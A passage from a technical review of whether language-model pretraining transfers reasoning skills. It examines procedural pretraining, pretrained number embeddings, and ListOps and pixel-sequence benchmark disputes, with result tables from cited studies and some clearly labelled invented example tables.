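On ListOps, the designed initialization added 18 points without any pretraining data, self-pretraining added 17, and the two together added only 21. A formula could therefore provide most of the benefit of self-pretraining for this network. The small extra gain from combining the two methods could also reflect a ceiling, since few models trained only on the LRA data score much above 60% on ListOps.

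This network isn't a transformer, and nobody has an equally good formula for a transformer's weights on ListOps. But the designed weights contain no knowledge of brackets or digits, so an 18-point gain on ListOps doesn't require such knowledge, and a transfer gain of that size isn't enough to show that pretraining taught it.

### Simple algorithms as pretraining data

Much recent work uses procedural data, which is generated by simple algorithms and has no meaning beyond its structure. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pretrained small transformers on this kind of data and fine-tuned them on tasks such as sorting and arithmetic. On multiplication, the best procedural pretraining beat pretraining on a large collection of web pages.

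*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for a wider set of tasks. Most of these results come from a tiny transformer with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers. In the recall task, the model must name the partner of one of 30 paired symbols. The accuracies are means over ten runs.

| Pretraining | Recall | Addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 82.7% |
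| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9% | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| Brackets without nesting, 4 kinds | 7.3% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 54.7% | 19.9% |
| Copying, attention layers only | 99.0% | 69.7% | 91.3% |

These gains aren't general. After pretraining on four kinds of nested brackets, a model nearly solves the recall task but does much worse at sorting. Pretraining on 16 kinds helps on all three tasks. Learning to handle nesting can't explain the difference, since both versions require it.

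The last two rows come from the same pretrained model. For the last row, Jiang and colleagues kept only the model's attention layers and reset the rest to random values before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 19% to 99% on recall and from 20% to 91% on sorting. The attention layers held something useful for both tasks, while other pretrained parts of the model lowered accuracy. Some of this harm may come from the learning rate, which was 0.001 in all the fine-tuning runs on these tasks and had been a poor choice for the fully trained GPT-2.

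Jiang and colleagues examined individual attention heads to find out what the attention layers contributed. After fine-tuning, some heads concentrated on a few tokens, while others spread their attention widely. Transferring only the three most concentrated heads preserved the benefit, but transferring the three most diffuse ones did not. They then forced three heads of a model without pretraining to be equally concentrated. That model did much worse on recall, so it matters which tokens the heads attend to, not only how sharply.

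They also shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement:

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained weights for the task | 98.9% | 87.8% | 98.7% |
| The same weights, shuffled | 17.2% | 61.0% | 94.2% |
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 82.7% |

Shuffling the weights removed almost the entire gain on recall and addition, but left about 70% of it on sorting. That is similar to ListOps, where the spread of GPT-2's weights recovered three quarters of the gain. The share of a gain that comes from the size of the weights alone evidently depends on the task, so a control on one task doesn't establish that share for another.

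### Procedural data before text

Procedural pretraining also helps models that later learn language. The 2023 claim was about transfer in the opposite direction, from text to other tasks. But if data with structure and no meaning prepares a network for text, then text may help with other tasks partly because it has the same kind of structure.

Jiang and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on procedural data and then on web text. Training the largest model first to merge two lists and remove duplicates lowered its perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3, compared with training on web text alone. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A smaller model first trained on about two million procedural tokens needed only 55% of the text to match the result of ordinary training.

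In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used richer data, generated from 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten states. A small random network computes each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Every sequence has its own random rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million of these tokens, then pretrained them as usual on text, mathematics or code. In most of their tests, perplexity fell by 4% to 6%.

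Lee and colleagues also replaced the cellular automata with web text in this first stage, and the text helped less. Even ten times as much text, 1.6 billion tokens, gave a perplexity about 5% worse than the automata did. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each method, so poor tuning of the text runs is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is still a little unfair to text as a source of general preparation, because the main stage already contained billions of tokens of text, which limited how much a little more could help.

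The two groups disagree about which layers carry the benefit to language. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers after the first stage hurt the models more than resetting any other part, and that keeping the feedforward layers did harm for web text. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring only the feedforward layers worked best for natural language, though attention mattered more for pure code. The difference might come from the procedural data, since inferring a new rule from context is unlike sorting or removing duplicates. General-purpose structure does not accumulate in a single place in a transformer.

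Lee and colleagues propose induction heads as one candidate for what attention learned. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated pattern. After training on cellular automata, models had 22 times as many heads with this behaviour as randomly initialized models. A comparison with a model trained on the same amount of text would be more informative, because text also teaches this behaviour. Lee and colleagues also report that training on automata beat a control that only improves the statistics of the starting weights.

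### Bracket strings before photographs

The same approach works for images. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) hid half of the closing brackets in strings of nested brackets and trained vision transformers to restore them. They then discarded the bracket embeddings and trained the models on images cut into patches. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2% on ImageNet and from 68.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

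The gain in image accuracy depended on structure in the pretraining data, even though recognizing images does not obviously require a skill like matching brackets. When Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the symbols in each string, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 67.2%, below that of a random start. Shuffling the pretrained model's weights instead left accuracy at 69.5%, so the size of the weights accounts for one of the 3.5 points gained. Attention and feedforward layers both contributed. Using only the last four pretrained layers gave 71.7%, almost the whole gain, whereas using only the first four gave 68.9%. Ordinary image pretraining, by contrast, is thought to help mostly through the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges.

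"Mimetic" initialization, which uses no training data, gives random attention weights a diagonal structure that researchers had observed in trained transformers. It raised accuracy by 1.2 points on ImageNet and 2.2 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.7 and 3.5 for bracket pretraining. On CIFAR-10 it reached 92.9%, against 92.8% for bracket pretraining. Much of the benefit of bracket pretraining on these image tasks therefore seems to come from starting with attention weights in a convenient form. Text pretraining could help in the same way, in which case its gain on image tasks would be weak evidence of reasoning.

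### A stack against a queue

The experiment that best separates these explanations is in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* by Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026). They built two pretraining tasks with identical inputs, which differ only in the rule for removing an item from memory. The model reads a series of instructions and has to list what is left at the end:

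```
push A, push B, pop, push C

Stack: pop removes the newest item   →  A and C remain
Queue: pop removes the oldest item   →  B and C remain
```

The models, with 135 or 360 million parameters, first learned one of these tasks and then went through ordinary pretraining on text. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions that require several facts, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how well its words matched the correct answer.

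Brief initial training on the stack and on the queue led to similar errors in predicting text, but the stack raised the smaller model's score on one question set by 3.9 points, while models that started with the queue did worse than models without this initial training. If any brief training on these symbols simply made optimization easier, the stack and the queue should have helped about equally. The stack's gains appeared on questions where each step needs the answer to the previous one, but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts.

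Shinnick and colleagues also tested the weights on an artificial task in which a model follows a chain of up to four links. Random weights with the same mean and spread as the stack-trained ones helped a little, and so did shuffled weights. The intact weights gave almost perfect accuracy, far higher than either. At least in this case, the model learned something from the stack that a better-scaled random start doesn't provide.

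It is less clear that what transfers is a skill with stacks. The queue is an easier task because its final contents are always the most recently pushed items, and a model needs only the number of pops to tell how many remain. With a stack, the model has to match each pop to a particular push, much as it would match brackets. The two tasks therefore differ in difficulty as well as in the kind of memory they use. Testing a hard task without nesting would help to separate these two effects. The experiment also doesn't distinguish a skill from useful attention patterns, since matching pops to pushes would presumably train attention to find the right earlier token.

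None of the studies of procedural data tested ListOps or pixel sequences. ListOps would be a natural task for comparing pretraining on a stack with pretraining on a queue, because solving nested lists from left to right requires a stack. A larger gain from the stack would be evidence that pretraining teaches a skill or a specific attention pattern, while equal gains would be evidence that it makes optimization easier.

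The stack exercise helped most when models practised it before the text, less in the middle of the text, and on average not at all afterwards. On the artificial chain task, models that practised the stack after the text ended up worse at following four links than models that never practised it. These results fit better with early training changing how the network learns everything that follows than with the model simply storing a skill and reusing it. A stored skill should be at least as available when the model has learned it more recently.

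## Experiments that change the input embedding or the input format

Shinnick and colleagues discarded the bracket embeddings when they moved transformers from bracket strings to photographs, so any gain had to come from the later layers. Ballout and colleagues instead kept the vectors that their language models had learned for words and numbers, and concluded that the high scores depended on keeping them. If they are right, part of the transfer gain comes from what a model learns about numbers from text, which is hard to describe as reasoning over brackets or pictures.

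### Three ways to feed in a pixel

A transformer needs a vector for each of the 256 brightness levels, and researchers have provided one in three ways.

Lu and colleagues used a new linear layer, and Rothermel and colleagues kept this format when they repeated the experiments. The layer multiplies the brightness *x* by one learned vector and adds another:

```
v(x) = x · w + b
```

Whatever values *w* and *b* start with, the 256 levels lie in order along a straight line.

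Tay and colleagues used an embedding table with one randomly initialized row per pixel intensity level, so the model had to learn from the training images which levels are similar.

Ballout and colleagues used the language model's own embeddings. GPT-2 has a single token for each number from "0" to "255", so each brightness level can have its own vector learned from text.

| Input | Parameters at GPT-2's vector length | What the model has before training |
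|---|---|---|
| New linear layer | 1,536 | the order of the levels and the distances between them |
| Fresh table | 196,608 | 256 unrelated symbols |
| Vectors learned from text | 196,608 | whatever text teaches about the numbers |

The description by Ballout and colleagues also allows a second reading, in which the brightness serves directly as a row number in the embedding table. GPT-2's first 256 rows belong to single bytes, so a pixel of brightness 33 would get the vector for the letter B, and anything GPT-2 learned about numbers would be irrelevant. Their remark that the word embeddings also cover small integers makes the first reading more likely.

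The models in the 2023 study's image comparison differ in their input as well as their pretraining. The published baselines received images as unrelated symbols, a handicap that a model trained from scratch with a linear input layer wouldn't have.

### Digits and operation names

A ListOps experiment can either reuse the language model's pretrained embedding table or train a new one. Lu and colleagues coded each token as a list of 15 numbers, with a single 1 and the rest 0, and passed it through a linear layer. Multiplying such a list by a matrix picks out one column, so the layer is equivalent to a new embedding table. Before training, the vector for 3 is no closer to the vector for 4 than to the vector for MAX.

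Vectors learned from text could help with the digits and also with the operations, because "max" and "min" appear in text about large and small things. The help with operations depends on the names in the data. *LapMerge* (2026), which uses the benchmark, lists the operators as MAX, MIN, MED and SM, and a language model probably doesn't associate "SM" with adding digits. The example that Ballout and colleagues print uses SUM instead. Swapping the names MAX and MIN throughout the data would be a simple test. It should slow learning in a model that relies on their meaning, but not in one with a newly initialized embedding table.

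Keeping the pretrained embeddings usually means keeping the pretrained tokenization too, and this alone can change arithmetic accuracy. *Tokenization counts* (2024) compares two ways of cutting long numbers into groups of digits for the same language model, starting from the left or from the right:

```
1234567   →   123 | 456 | 7     from the left
1234567   →   1 | 234 | 567     from the right
```

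Grouping digits from left to right worked about as well as grouping them from right to left when the sum had as many digits as the numbers added. When the sum had more digits, accuracy with left-to-right grouping fell to 8.25%. ListOps has only single digits, so it avoids this problem, but a pretrained tokenizer may still split an operation name into several tokens and lengthen the expression.

Input length matters because some models have a fixed number of position embeddings. BERT normally has 512 and GPT-2 has 1,024, but ListOps expressions can be up to 2,000 tokens long. Rothermel and colleagues increased GPT-2's position embeddings to 2,000 and trained them with the rest of the model. Ballout and colleagues shortened the expressions to 200 to 500 tokens, which fits BERT. They don't explain how BERT processed images of 1,024 pixels.

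### The dispute over GPT-2's 21.0%

Ballout and colleagues base their claim mainly on GPT-2. Their version scored 62.0% on the pixel sequences, while the fully trained GPT-2 of Lu and colleagues scored 21.0%. Ballout and colleagues describe the two training procedures as similar and call the input layer the key difference, but they don't report a run of their own with a new input layer.

Lu and colleagues had already published results that point to a different cause. They started from the frozen model and trained further parts of it, without changing the learning rate:

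| Main layers trained | Pixel sequences | ListOps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Feedforward | 38.2% | 36.0% |
| Attention | 23.0% | 36.8% |
| Both | 21.0% | 35.8% |

All four versions have the same kind of new input layer, but accuracy on the images collapses only when the attention layers are trained, so the new input layer alone can't explain the collapse. Lu and colleagues called the unchanged training settings suboptimal and warned that training the attention layers can make the model diverge.

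Rothermel and colleagues' tuned GPT-2 also had a new input layer, yet it scored 67.8% on the pixel sequences, 5.8 points above the 62.0% that Ballout and colleagues credited to pretrained embeddings. Rothermel and colleagues' randomly initialized GPT-2 matched that 62.0%. Both of their versions also did better on ListOps than Ballout and colleagues' GPT-2, although they were given full-length expressions. Pretrained embeddings are therefore not necessary for GPT-2 to do well on either task.

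The learning rate may explain the whole jump from 21.0% to 62.0%. Ballout and colleagues report a rate of 0.0003 for T5. If they also used it for GPT-2, it was less than a third of the 0.001 that had caused the problem.

Pretrained embeddings could still help, even if they aren't necessary. Rothermel and colleagues never tried them, so their 67.8% might have been higher with them. The two groups also trained for different lengths of time and tuned differently, so the 5.8-point difference is a poor measure of the embeddings' effect.

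Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that training the input layer of a frozen model hardly matters when the inputs are single pixels. They trained only the output layer and layer norms of GPT-2 and kept the input layer random. Accuracy on the pixel sequences was 39%, and it didn't change when they trained the input layer too. On patches of 16 pixels, training the input layer raised accuracy from 54% to 60%. The difference makes sense, because a random input layer already places single brightness levels in order along a line in the vector space, whereas a patch has 16 values to combine. ListOps accuracy was 36% in both cases, which is what a model would get by guessing from the outermost operation, so the ListOps result is no evidence about the embeddings.

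### Two frozen T5 models

The other comparison in the 2023 paper looks more dramatic. A frozen T5 with its own embeddings scored 54.1% on ListOps, and a frozen T5 with a new input layer, from Lu and colleagues, scored 15.4%. But the embeddings are only one of several differences:

| | Ballout and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | learned from text, kept fixed | new, trained on ListOps |
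| Model | T5-Small, encoder and decoder | base-size T5, encoder only |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 for T5-Base, none given for this run | 0.001 |
| Known faults in the expressions | none reported | cut to 512 tokens, closing brackets missing |
| Accuracy | 54.1% | 15.4% |

The output layers may differ as well. T5-Small has 32 layer norms with 512 parameters each, or about 16,000 in total, and a layer that turns one vector into ten scores needs about 5,000 more. Ballout and colleagues count 2 million trained parameters, so either their output layer is much larger or they trained something else too. In both cases, the trained parameters could contribute more to the results than a reader would expect from a model described as "frozen".

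BERT scored 38.3% in the same experiment by Lu and colleagues, so a new input layer doesn't generally ruin a frozen language model's performance, and the problem was specific to T5.

One possible explanation for the frozen T5's low score is the size of its input vectors. Kim, Balasubramanian and Kang (2024), in *On Initializing Transformers with Pre-trained Embeddings*, measured the spread of the values in several embedding tables. The standard deviation was about 23 for T5 and 0.04 for BERT on the same kinds of text, compared with roughly 0.01 for a standard random start. T5's layers have learned to add their outputs to very large vectors. If a new input layer supplies much smaller ones, those outputs could overwhelm the input before the later layers can use it. Nobody seems to have tested this, but multiplying the new vectors by a constant would be an easy way to do so. If that fixed the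 low score, the cause would have been the scale of the input rather than missing knowledge of numbers.

### What text teaches a model about numbers

There is better evidence that number embeddings matter, although it comes from ordinary addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the vectors that GPT-2 and other language models have for the numbers 0 to 520. Each entry of the vector traces a curve as the number goes up, and Fourier analysis breaks that curve into waves that each repeat after a fixed number of steps, called the period. Apart from slow waves, which track a number's rough size, the strongest waves had periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

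A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it encodes the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers. A wave of period 5 gives the remainder after division by 5, and a wave of period 2.5 also repeats every five numbers.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether this helps by training models to add two numbers up to 260, using 27,400 examples in five phrasings.

| Model | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
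|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion parameters | random | 94.44% |
| GPT-2-XL | pretrained | 99.74% |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | random | 53.95% |
| GPT-2-small | pretrained embeddings, all else random | 100% |

In the last row, they kept the embeddings fixed and trained everything else. Five training runs with different random seeds gave the same result, and the model also learned much faster. The attention and feedforward layers had never been trained on text, so here the embeddings alone produced the gain.

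The mistakes fit this explanation. When GPT-2-XL was trained from random weights, its wrong answers were off by at most 2, and its embeddings had none of the fast waves. It had learned to estimate the size of the sum but not to get the last digit exactly right. Zhou and colleagues also removed waves from the pretrained version after fine-tuning. Without the fast waves in its attention outputs, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Without the slow waves in its feedforward outputs, accuracy fell to 35.9%, with errors that were multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100.

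The 46-point gain for GPT-2-small is probably not a reliable estimate of how much pretrained embeddings help. Zhou and colleagues used the same starting learning rate, 0.00005, for both versions and report no sweep, so a randomly initialized GPT-2-small might do much better at another rate. GPT-2 also normally uses the same embedding table to represent input tokens and to score possible answers, so the pretrained table probably helped with both input and output. A ListOps model with a new ten-way output layer would benefit only at the input.

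### From addition to SUM_MOD and pixels

The fast waves are interesting for ListOps because SUM_MOD keeps only the last digit of a sum. A wave of period 10 turns each digit *n* into an angle of 36° × *n*, and adding angles discards full turns automatically:

```
9 + 8   →   324° + 288°  =  612°  =  360° + 252°
252° / 36°  =  7
```

So a model with this wave in its embeddings already has its digits in a convenient form for SUM_MOD. It still has to learn the operation. An embedding stores an angle *a* as the pair cos *a* and sin *a*, and adding two such pairs doesn't add the angles. The network needs products:

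```
cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b
```

The model also has to convert the result of each inner list back into the same form so that the enclosing list can use it. This structure doesn't help the model find where a list begins and ends. MAX, MIN and MED depend on the numerical order of the digits, which the low-frequency waves encode.

Pretrained number vectors also matter much less for ListOps than for the addition task. In the addition examples, each number from 0 to 260 appears as an input only about 210 times. In the LRA version of ListOps, each of the ten digits appears more than a million times in the training set, so a model with a fresh embedding table has plenty of data to learn ten useful vectors. The matched comparison of GPT-2 by Rothermel and colleagues is consistent with this, since the model with a fresh table and random layers reached 57.6%.

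For pixels, the slow waves are useful because they place similar brightness levels close together. The fast waves are unhelpful because they make level 100 resemble level 110 and differ from level 105, a pattern that has no meaning in a picture. Vectors learned from text should therefore be better than a newly initialized embedding table at the start of training, but they have no obvious advantage over a linear layer.

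A model can learn structured number embeddings without text. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained small transformers from scratch to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, programs that produce random-looking numbers by a fixed rule. In their basic setting, the model reads 256 different numbers, as many as there are pixel brightness levels. The generators shift and rotate a number's binary digits, and the learned embeddings grouped numbers by the runs of zeros in their binary form.

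The structure that emerges suits the data, so it is binary in this case and decimal in text. Learning it takes a lot of data. The basic training set contains each of the 256 numbers about two million times, while the CIFAR-10 training pictures contain each brightness level about 180,000 times on average. Pretrained number vectors may therefore help a model that reads pixels through an embedding table more than they help one that reads ListOps digits.

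### The missing brackets

Errors can also enter the input before it reaches the embedding. The code of Lu and colleagues cut ListOps expressions to 512 tokens, and its tokenizer dropped their closing brackets because it kept only letters and digits.

Nangia and Bowman designed ListOps to have a single correct parsing strategy, but without closing brackets the input is ambiguous. The more items follow an inner list, the more places it could have ended.

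The cut at 512 tokens removes about three quarters of each of the longest expressions. Its effect on the answer depends on the operation. If the outermost operation is MAX and a 9 appears in its list before the cut, the answer is 9 whatever comes later. If the outermost operation is SUM_MOD, a single missing random digit makes every answer equally likely.

Neither fault affects the start of the string, so a model can still guess from the outermost operation. But the faults remove most of the accuracy it could gain by learning anything beyond that guess, so even a model that could evaluate brackets perfectly would have had little chance to show it. The best ListOps score that Lu and colleagues obtained from any frozen language model was 38.4%.

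It is less clear whether the faults also affected the baselines published by Tay and colleagues, which both transfer studies used. In 2021, Rothermel and colleagues wrote that the LRA code had "only recently" been fixed, so at least some public version had the same problems. Tay and colleagues' results page is dated November 8, 2020, and still lists 36.37% for the plain transformer. On that page, they invite users to report implementation problems and promise to rerun the affected models, but they mention neither these faults nor any rerun. The repository has been closed to changes since February 2025.

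The scores don't settle whether the baselines were affected either. One would expect 36% accuracy from damaged expressions, but short training on intact ones could also produce it. Coser and colleagues got only 40.2% from the plain transformer after training it for far longer. If the baselines were affected, part of T5's 27-point lead on ListOps would come from reading the whole expression. Current work avoids the problem. *LapMerge*, for instance, keeps the brackets and allows up to 2,048 tokens.

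### Dividing the gain between embedding and body

One experiment would settle most of the dispute over embeddings. It treats the embedding and the body, meaning the attention and feedforward layers, as two separate choices, each either pretrained or new. Write A(*e*, *b*) for the accuracy of the resulting model, where 1 means pretrained and 0 means new:

```
total gain    =  A(1,1) − A(0,0)

embedding     =  A(1,0) − A(0,0)
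body          =  A(0,1) − A(0,0)
interaction   =  A(1,1) − A(1,0) − A(0,1) + A(0,0)
```

The last three lines add up to the first. The interaction is the part of the gain that appears only when both are pretrained. It could be large, because the body of a language model has learned to work with those particular vectors. Suppose the four accuracies were as follows:

| Invented accuracies | New body | Pretrained body |
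|---|---|---|
| New embedding | 45% | 48% |
| Pretrained embedding | 50% | 64% |

The total gain is 19 points, of which the embedding contributes 5, the body 3 and their interaction 11. If a researcher replaced only the pretrained model's embedding, accuracy would fall from 64% to 48%, and the researcher might credit the embedding with all 16 points, although 11 of them come from the interaction. Ballout and colleagues had this kind of comparison in mind, so even a perfectly matched version would mix the embedding's own contribution with the interaction.

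Existing results fill in only some of the cells:

| Model and task | Both new | Embedding pretrained | Body pretrained | Both pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pixel sequences | 62.0% | | 67.8% | 62.0% (other group) |
| GPT-2, ListOps | 57.6% | | 56.3% | 43.2% (other group, shorter expressions) |
| GPT-2-small, addition | 54.0% | 100% | | |
| GPT-2-XL, addition | 94.4% | | | 99.7% |
| T5-Base, ListOps | | | | 64.2% |

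No row is complete, and the row for T5, on which the ListOps claim mostly rests, has a single entry.

The cell with a pretrained embedding and a new body is the easiest to get wrong. Kim and colleagues trained this kind of model on several language tasks and included two useful controls. In one, they rescaled the pretrained vectors to the spread of a standard random start. In the other, they shuffled the table, which keeps its values but destroys the relations between tokens. On MNLI, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they got these accuracies:

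| Embedding in a new transformer | Vectors from BERT | Vectors from T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random start | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Pretrained | 66.3% | 53.6% |
| Pretrained, rescaled | 60.3% | 60.8% |
| Pretrained, shuffled | 61.0% | 50.1% |

BERT's vectors raised accuracy by about five points, and shuffling them removed the gain, so the relations between tokens mattered. T5's vectors were too large for the new transformer's layers and lowered accuracy until Kim and colleagues rescaled them. Without rescaling, someone might wrongly conclude that T5's vectors contain nothing useful. But rescaling removed the entire gain from BERT's vectors, so the experiment would need to include both the original and rescaled vectors.

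Position codes cause a related problem. BERT and GPT-2 add them to the token vectors, whereas T5 handles position inside attention. Kim and colleagues tested word vectors from GloVe, an older method, on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". Accuracy was 87.3% when they added position codes at the original scale, but only 12.9% when they added them after rescaling. Position codes could hide number structure in a new transformer in the same way.

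All four cells should use the same tokenization, and each needs its own learning-rate sweep. Five rates and three seeds per cell make 60 training runs, which is manageable for T5-Small with its 60 million parameters.

The image tasks need one more control, which would randomly shuffle the number vectors among the brightness levels, so that level 12 might get the vector for "137". This would keep all the vectors and their spread but break the link between number and brightness. If accuracy stayed the same, the models would not be using what they had learned from text about the order of numbers. A new linear layer should be the third embedding option, because it provides that order without any text.

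## Tests on longer expressions and separate operations

Even a perfectly matched comparison of embeddings would only yield average accuracies. An average over expressions like those in training can't show whether a model has learned to evaluate any expression or has only learned a few partial rules that often work. Separate scores for each operation, nesting depth and length can help tell the two apart.

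### What an average hides

Suppose two models have the same ListOps score, which breaks down by outermost operation as follows:

| Outermost operation | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80% | 62% |
| MIN | 80% | 62% |
| MED | 78% | 62% |
| SUM | 10% | 62% |
| Average | 62% | 62% |

Model A can't add. Model B may have the whole procedure and make occasional mistakes in any list.

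Longer expressions provide another test. Suppose a model solves an expression list by list, gets each list wrong with the same small probability ε, and any mistake ruins the answer. Its accuracy on *n* lists, and on *m* times as many, is then:

```
A(n)      =  (1 − ε)^n
A(m · n)  =  A(n)^m
```

A model that scores 99.9% on short expressions should score about 99% on expressions ten times as long. This estimate is slightly pessimistic, because MAX and MIN often return the right answer even when one of their inputs is wrong. If accuracy falls well below 99%, the model probably learned something specific to the lengths or depths in its training data.

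### BERT without modular addition

In their 2023 follow-up study of BERT, Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on expressions of 200 to 400 tokens, and it scored 61.6%. They noticed that BERT couldn't solve modular addition, so they made an easier version of the task. They replaced SUM and MED with FIRST and LAST, which return the first and last items in a list. BERT scored 95.1% on this version.

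BERT's score of 61.6% gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on operations other than SUM. If the four operations are equally common in the outermost position and BERT gets 10% on SUM by guessing, its average on the other three is (4 × 61.6 − 10) / 3, or about 79%. Some of the 21-point shortfall may also be due to addition, since a wrong inner SUM can make the answer to an outer MAX or MED wrong.

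The swap doesn't isolate the effect of addition, because FIRST and LAST also let a model ignore most of an expression:

```
[ FIRST 7 [ MAX ... ] [ MIN ... ] 2 ]   →  7
[ SUM   7 [ MAX ... ] [ MIN ... ] 2 ]   →  depends on both inner lists
```

The choice of operations can greatly affect the accuracy of Ordered Memory, the recurrent network with a stack-like memory. Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023), in *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines*, trained it on the original, shorter ListOps data. It scored 99.9% with 90,000 examples but only 61.2% with 20,000. With 20,000 examples from a version that adds FIRST, LAST and PRODUCT, it scored 92.2% after the same 50 passes through the data and 97.8% after 100.

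The second dataset may also contain shallower expressions, as Borisov and colleagues point out. A network that can learn all of ListOps scored 61% when it had too little data, and gained 31 points on a different mix of operations. BERT's gain of 33.5 points is therefore a poor measure of how much addition alone lowered its score.

### T5 on sums alone

*Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, tests addition directly. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of T5 on expressions of 50 to 100 tokens, some with all four operations and some with only SUM. They trained each model either to give just the answer or to write out the solution first. In the medium-length format shown here, each written step names an operation, lists its inputs and gives the result.

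| Model | All operations, answer only | All operations, with steps | Only SUM, answer only | Only SUM, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, 60 million parameters | 65.1% | 82.2% | 11.3% | 57.6% |
| T5-Base, 220 million | 65.3% | 99.6% | 11.2% | 99.6% |
| T5-Large, 770 million | 65.9% | 99.5% | 10.9% | 99.1% |
| T5-3B, 2.7 billion | 65.8% | 99.2% | 11.0% | 99.1% |

Without written steps, every model does about as badly on sums as random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. This failure has nothing to do with nesting, because brackets make no difference when every operation is SUM_MOD:

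```
[ SUM 4 [ SUM 8 7 ] 6 ]   →   4 + 5 + 6  =  15       →  5
                              4 + 8 + 7 + 6  =  25   →  5
```

The models only had to add the numbers and keep the last digit of the sum. If T5's number vectors contain waves that encode the last digit, as GPT-2's do, those waves weren't enough for this task. But Ballout and colleagues don't describe a learning-rate sweep, so another learning rate might have worked.

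The scores on all four operations support the 2023 claim more strongly. To make guessing from the first operation less useful, the researchers raised the largest number from 9 to 29, which cuts the accuracy of that guess from about 35% to about 9%. T5-Base's accuracy fell only from about 70% to 65%, so most of its score must come from using the lists' contents. By the same estimate as for BERT, it gets about 83% on MAX, MIN and MED.

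Increasing the model's size 45-fold added less than one point to the answer-only score, while training with written steps raised T5-Base from 65% to nearly 100%. The steps show the model the value of every inner list during training and give it more computation before it answers, but this experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Steps also make each training example far more informative. T5-Large scored 66.1% after training on 2,000 examples with steps, about the same as with 98,000 examples without them. After pretraining on text, T5 still needed training on the steps to carry out the procedure reliably.

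### BERT on longer expressions

Ballout and colleagues also trained BERT on short expressions and tested it on longer ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original operations | With FIRST and LAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–50 tokens | 20–50 tokens | 68.0% | 99.9% |
| 20–50 tokens | 50–200 tokens | 47.2% | 76.1% |
| 20–50 tokens | 200–400 tokens | 30.1% | 52.5% |
| 200–400 tokens | 200–400 tokens | 61.6% | 95.1% |

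They concluded that BERT generalizes to longer sequences because its accuracies of 76.1% and 52.5% are well above the 10% expected by chance. They linked this generalization to the step-by-step strategy they believed they had found in its attention patterns.

Ten percent is too low a baseline, because guessing from the outermost operation gets about 35%. BERT scored 30.1% on the longest original expressions, which is worse than that guessing would do. It scored 47.2% on expressions of 50 to 200 tokens, about 12 points better than guessing from the outermost operation, so part of what it had learned did carry over to moderately longer inputs.

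On the easier version, the guess is right about 34% of the time if the outermost list has eight inputs (57% for MAX and MIN, 10% for FIRST and LAST). BERT did clearly better, at 52.5%. But the test expressions are on average about 8.6 times as long as the training ones, and a model with the same error rate per list would have dropped only from 99.9% to about 99%. Lack of capacity can't explain the shortfall, because BERT reached 95.1% when it trained on expressions of that length. When it trained on short expressions, it learned a different solution. The same calculation is less useful for the original version, where a model that starts at 68% would fall a long way even if its error rate per list stayed the same.

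The way BERT encodes position could explain some of the drop. BERT has a separate learned vector for each position, and fine-tuning on expressions of up to 50 tokens leaves most of the later vectors unchanged from text pretraining. T5, which has no such vectors, lost much less accuracy on longer expressions. After training on 50 to 100 tokens, T5-Large scored 63.5% on 100 to 200 tokens, only 2.4 points lower than on the training lengths.

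Position codes make a large difference to transformers trained from scratch. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained transformers on a million ListOps expressions of 5 to 40 tokens and tested them on expressions of 60 to 80 tokens. A transformer with fixed sinusoidal position codes scored 9.8%, one without position codes scored 32.1%, and one that weakens attention with distance scored 55.1%. A model may therefore fail on longer inputs because the positions are unfamiliar, not because it lacks a procedure for handling brackets.

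Even with written steps, T5 didn't learn a fully general procedure. T5-Large's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 91.2% when the expressions doubled in length, but it would have been about 99% if the error rate per list had stayed the same. T5 did worse with unfamiliar numbers. When Ballout and colleagues trained T5-Base on numbers from 0 to 9 and tested it on numbers up to 29, it scored 33% with steps and 32% without. T5 had seen those larger numbers in text, but that apparently didn't help it apply MAX or MIN to them.

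### Nesting depth without extra length

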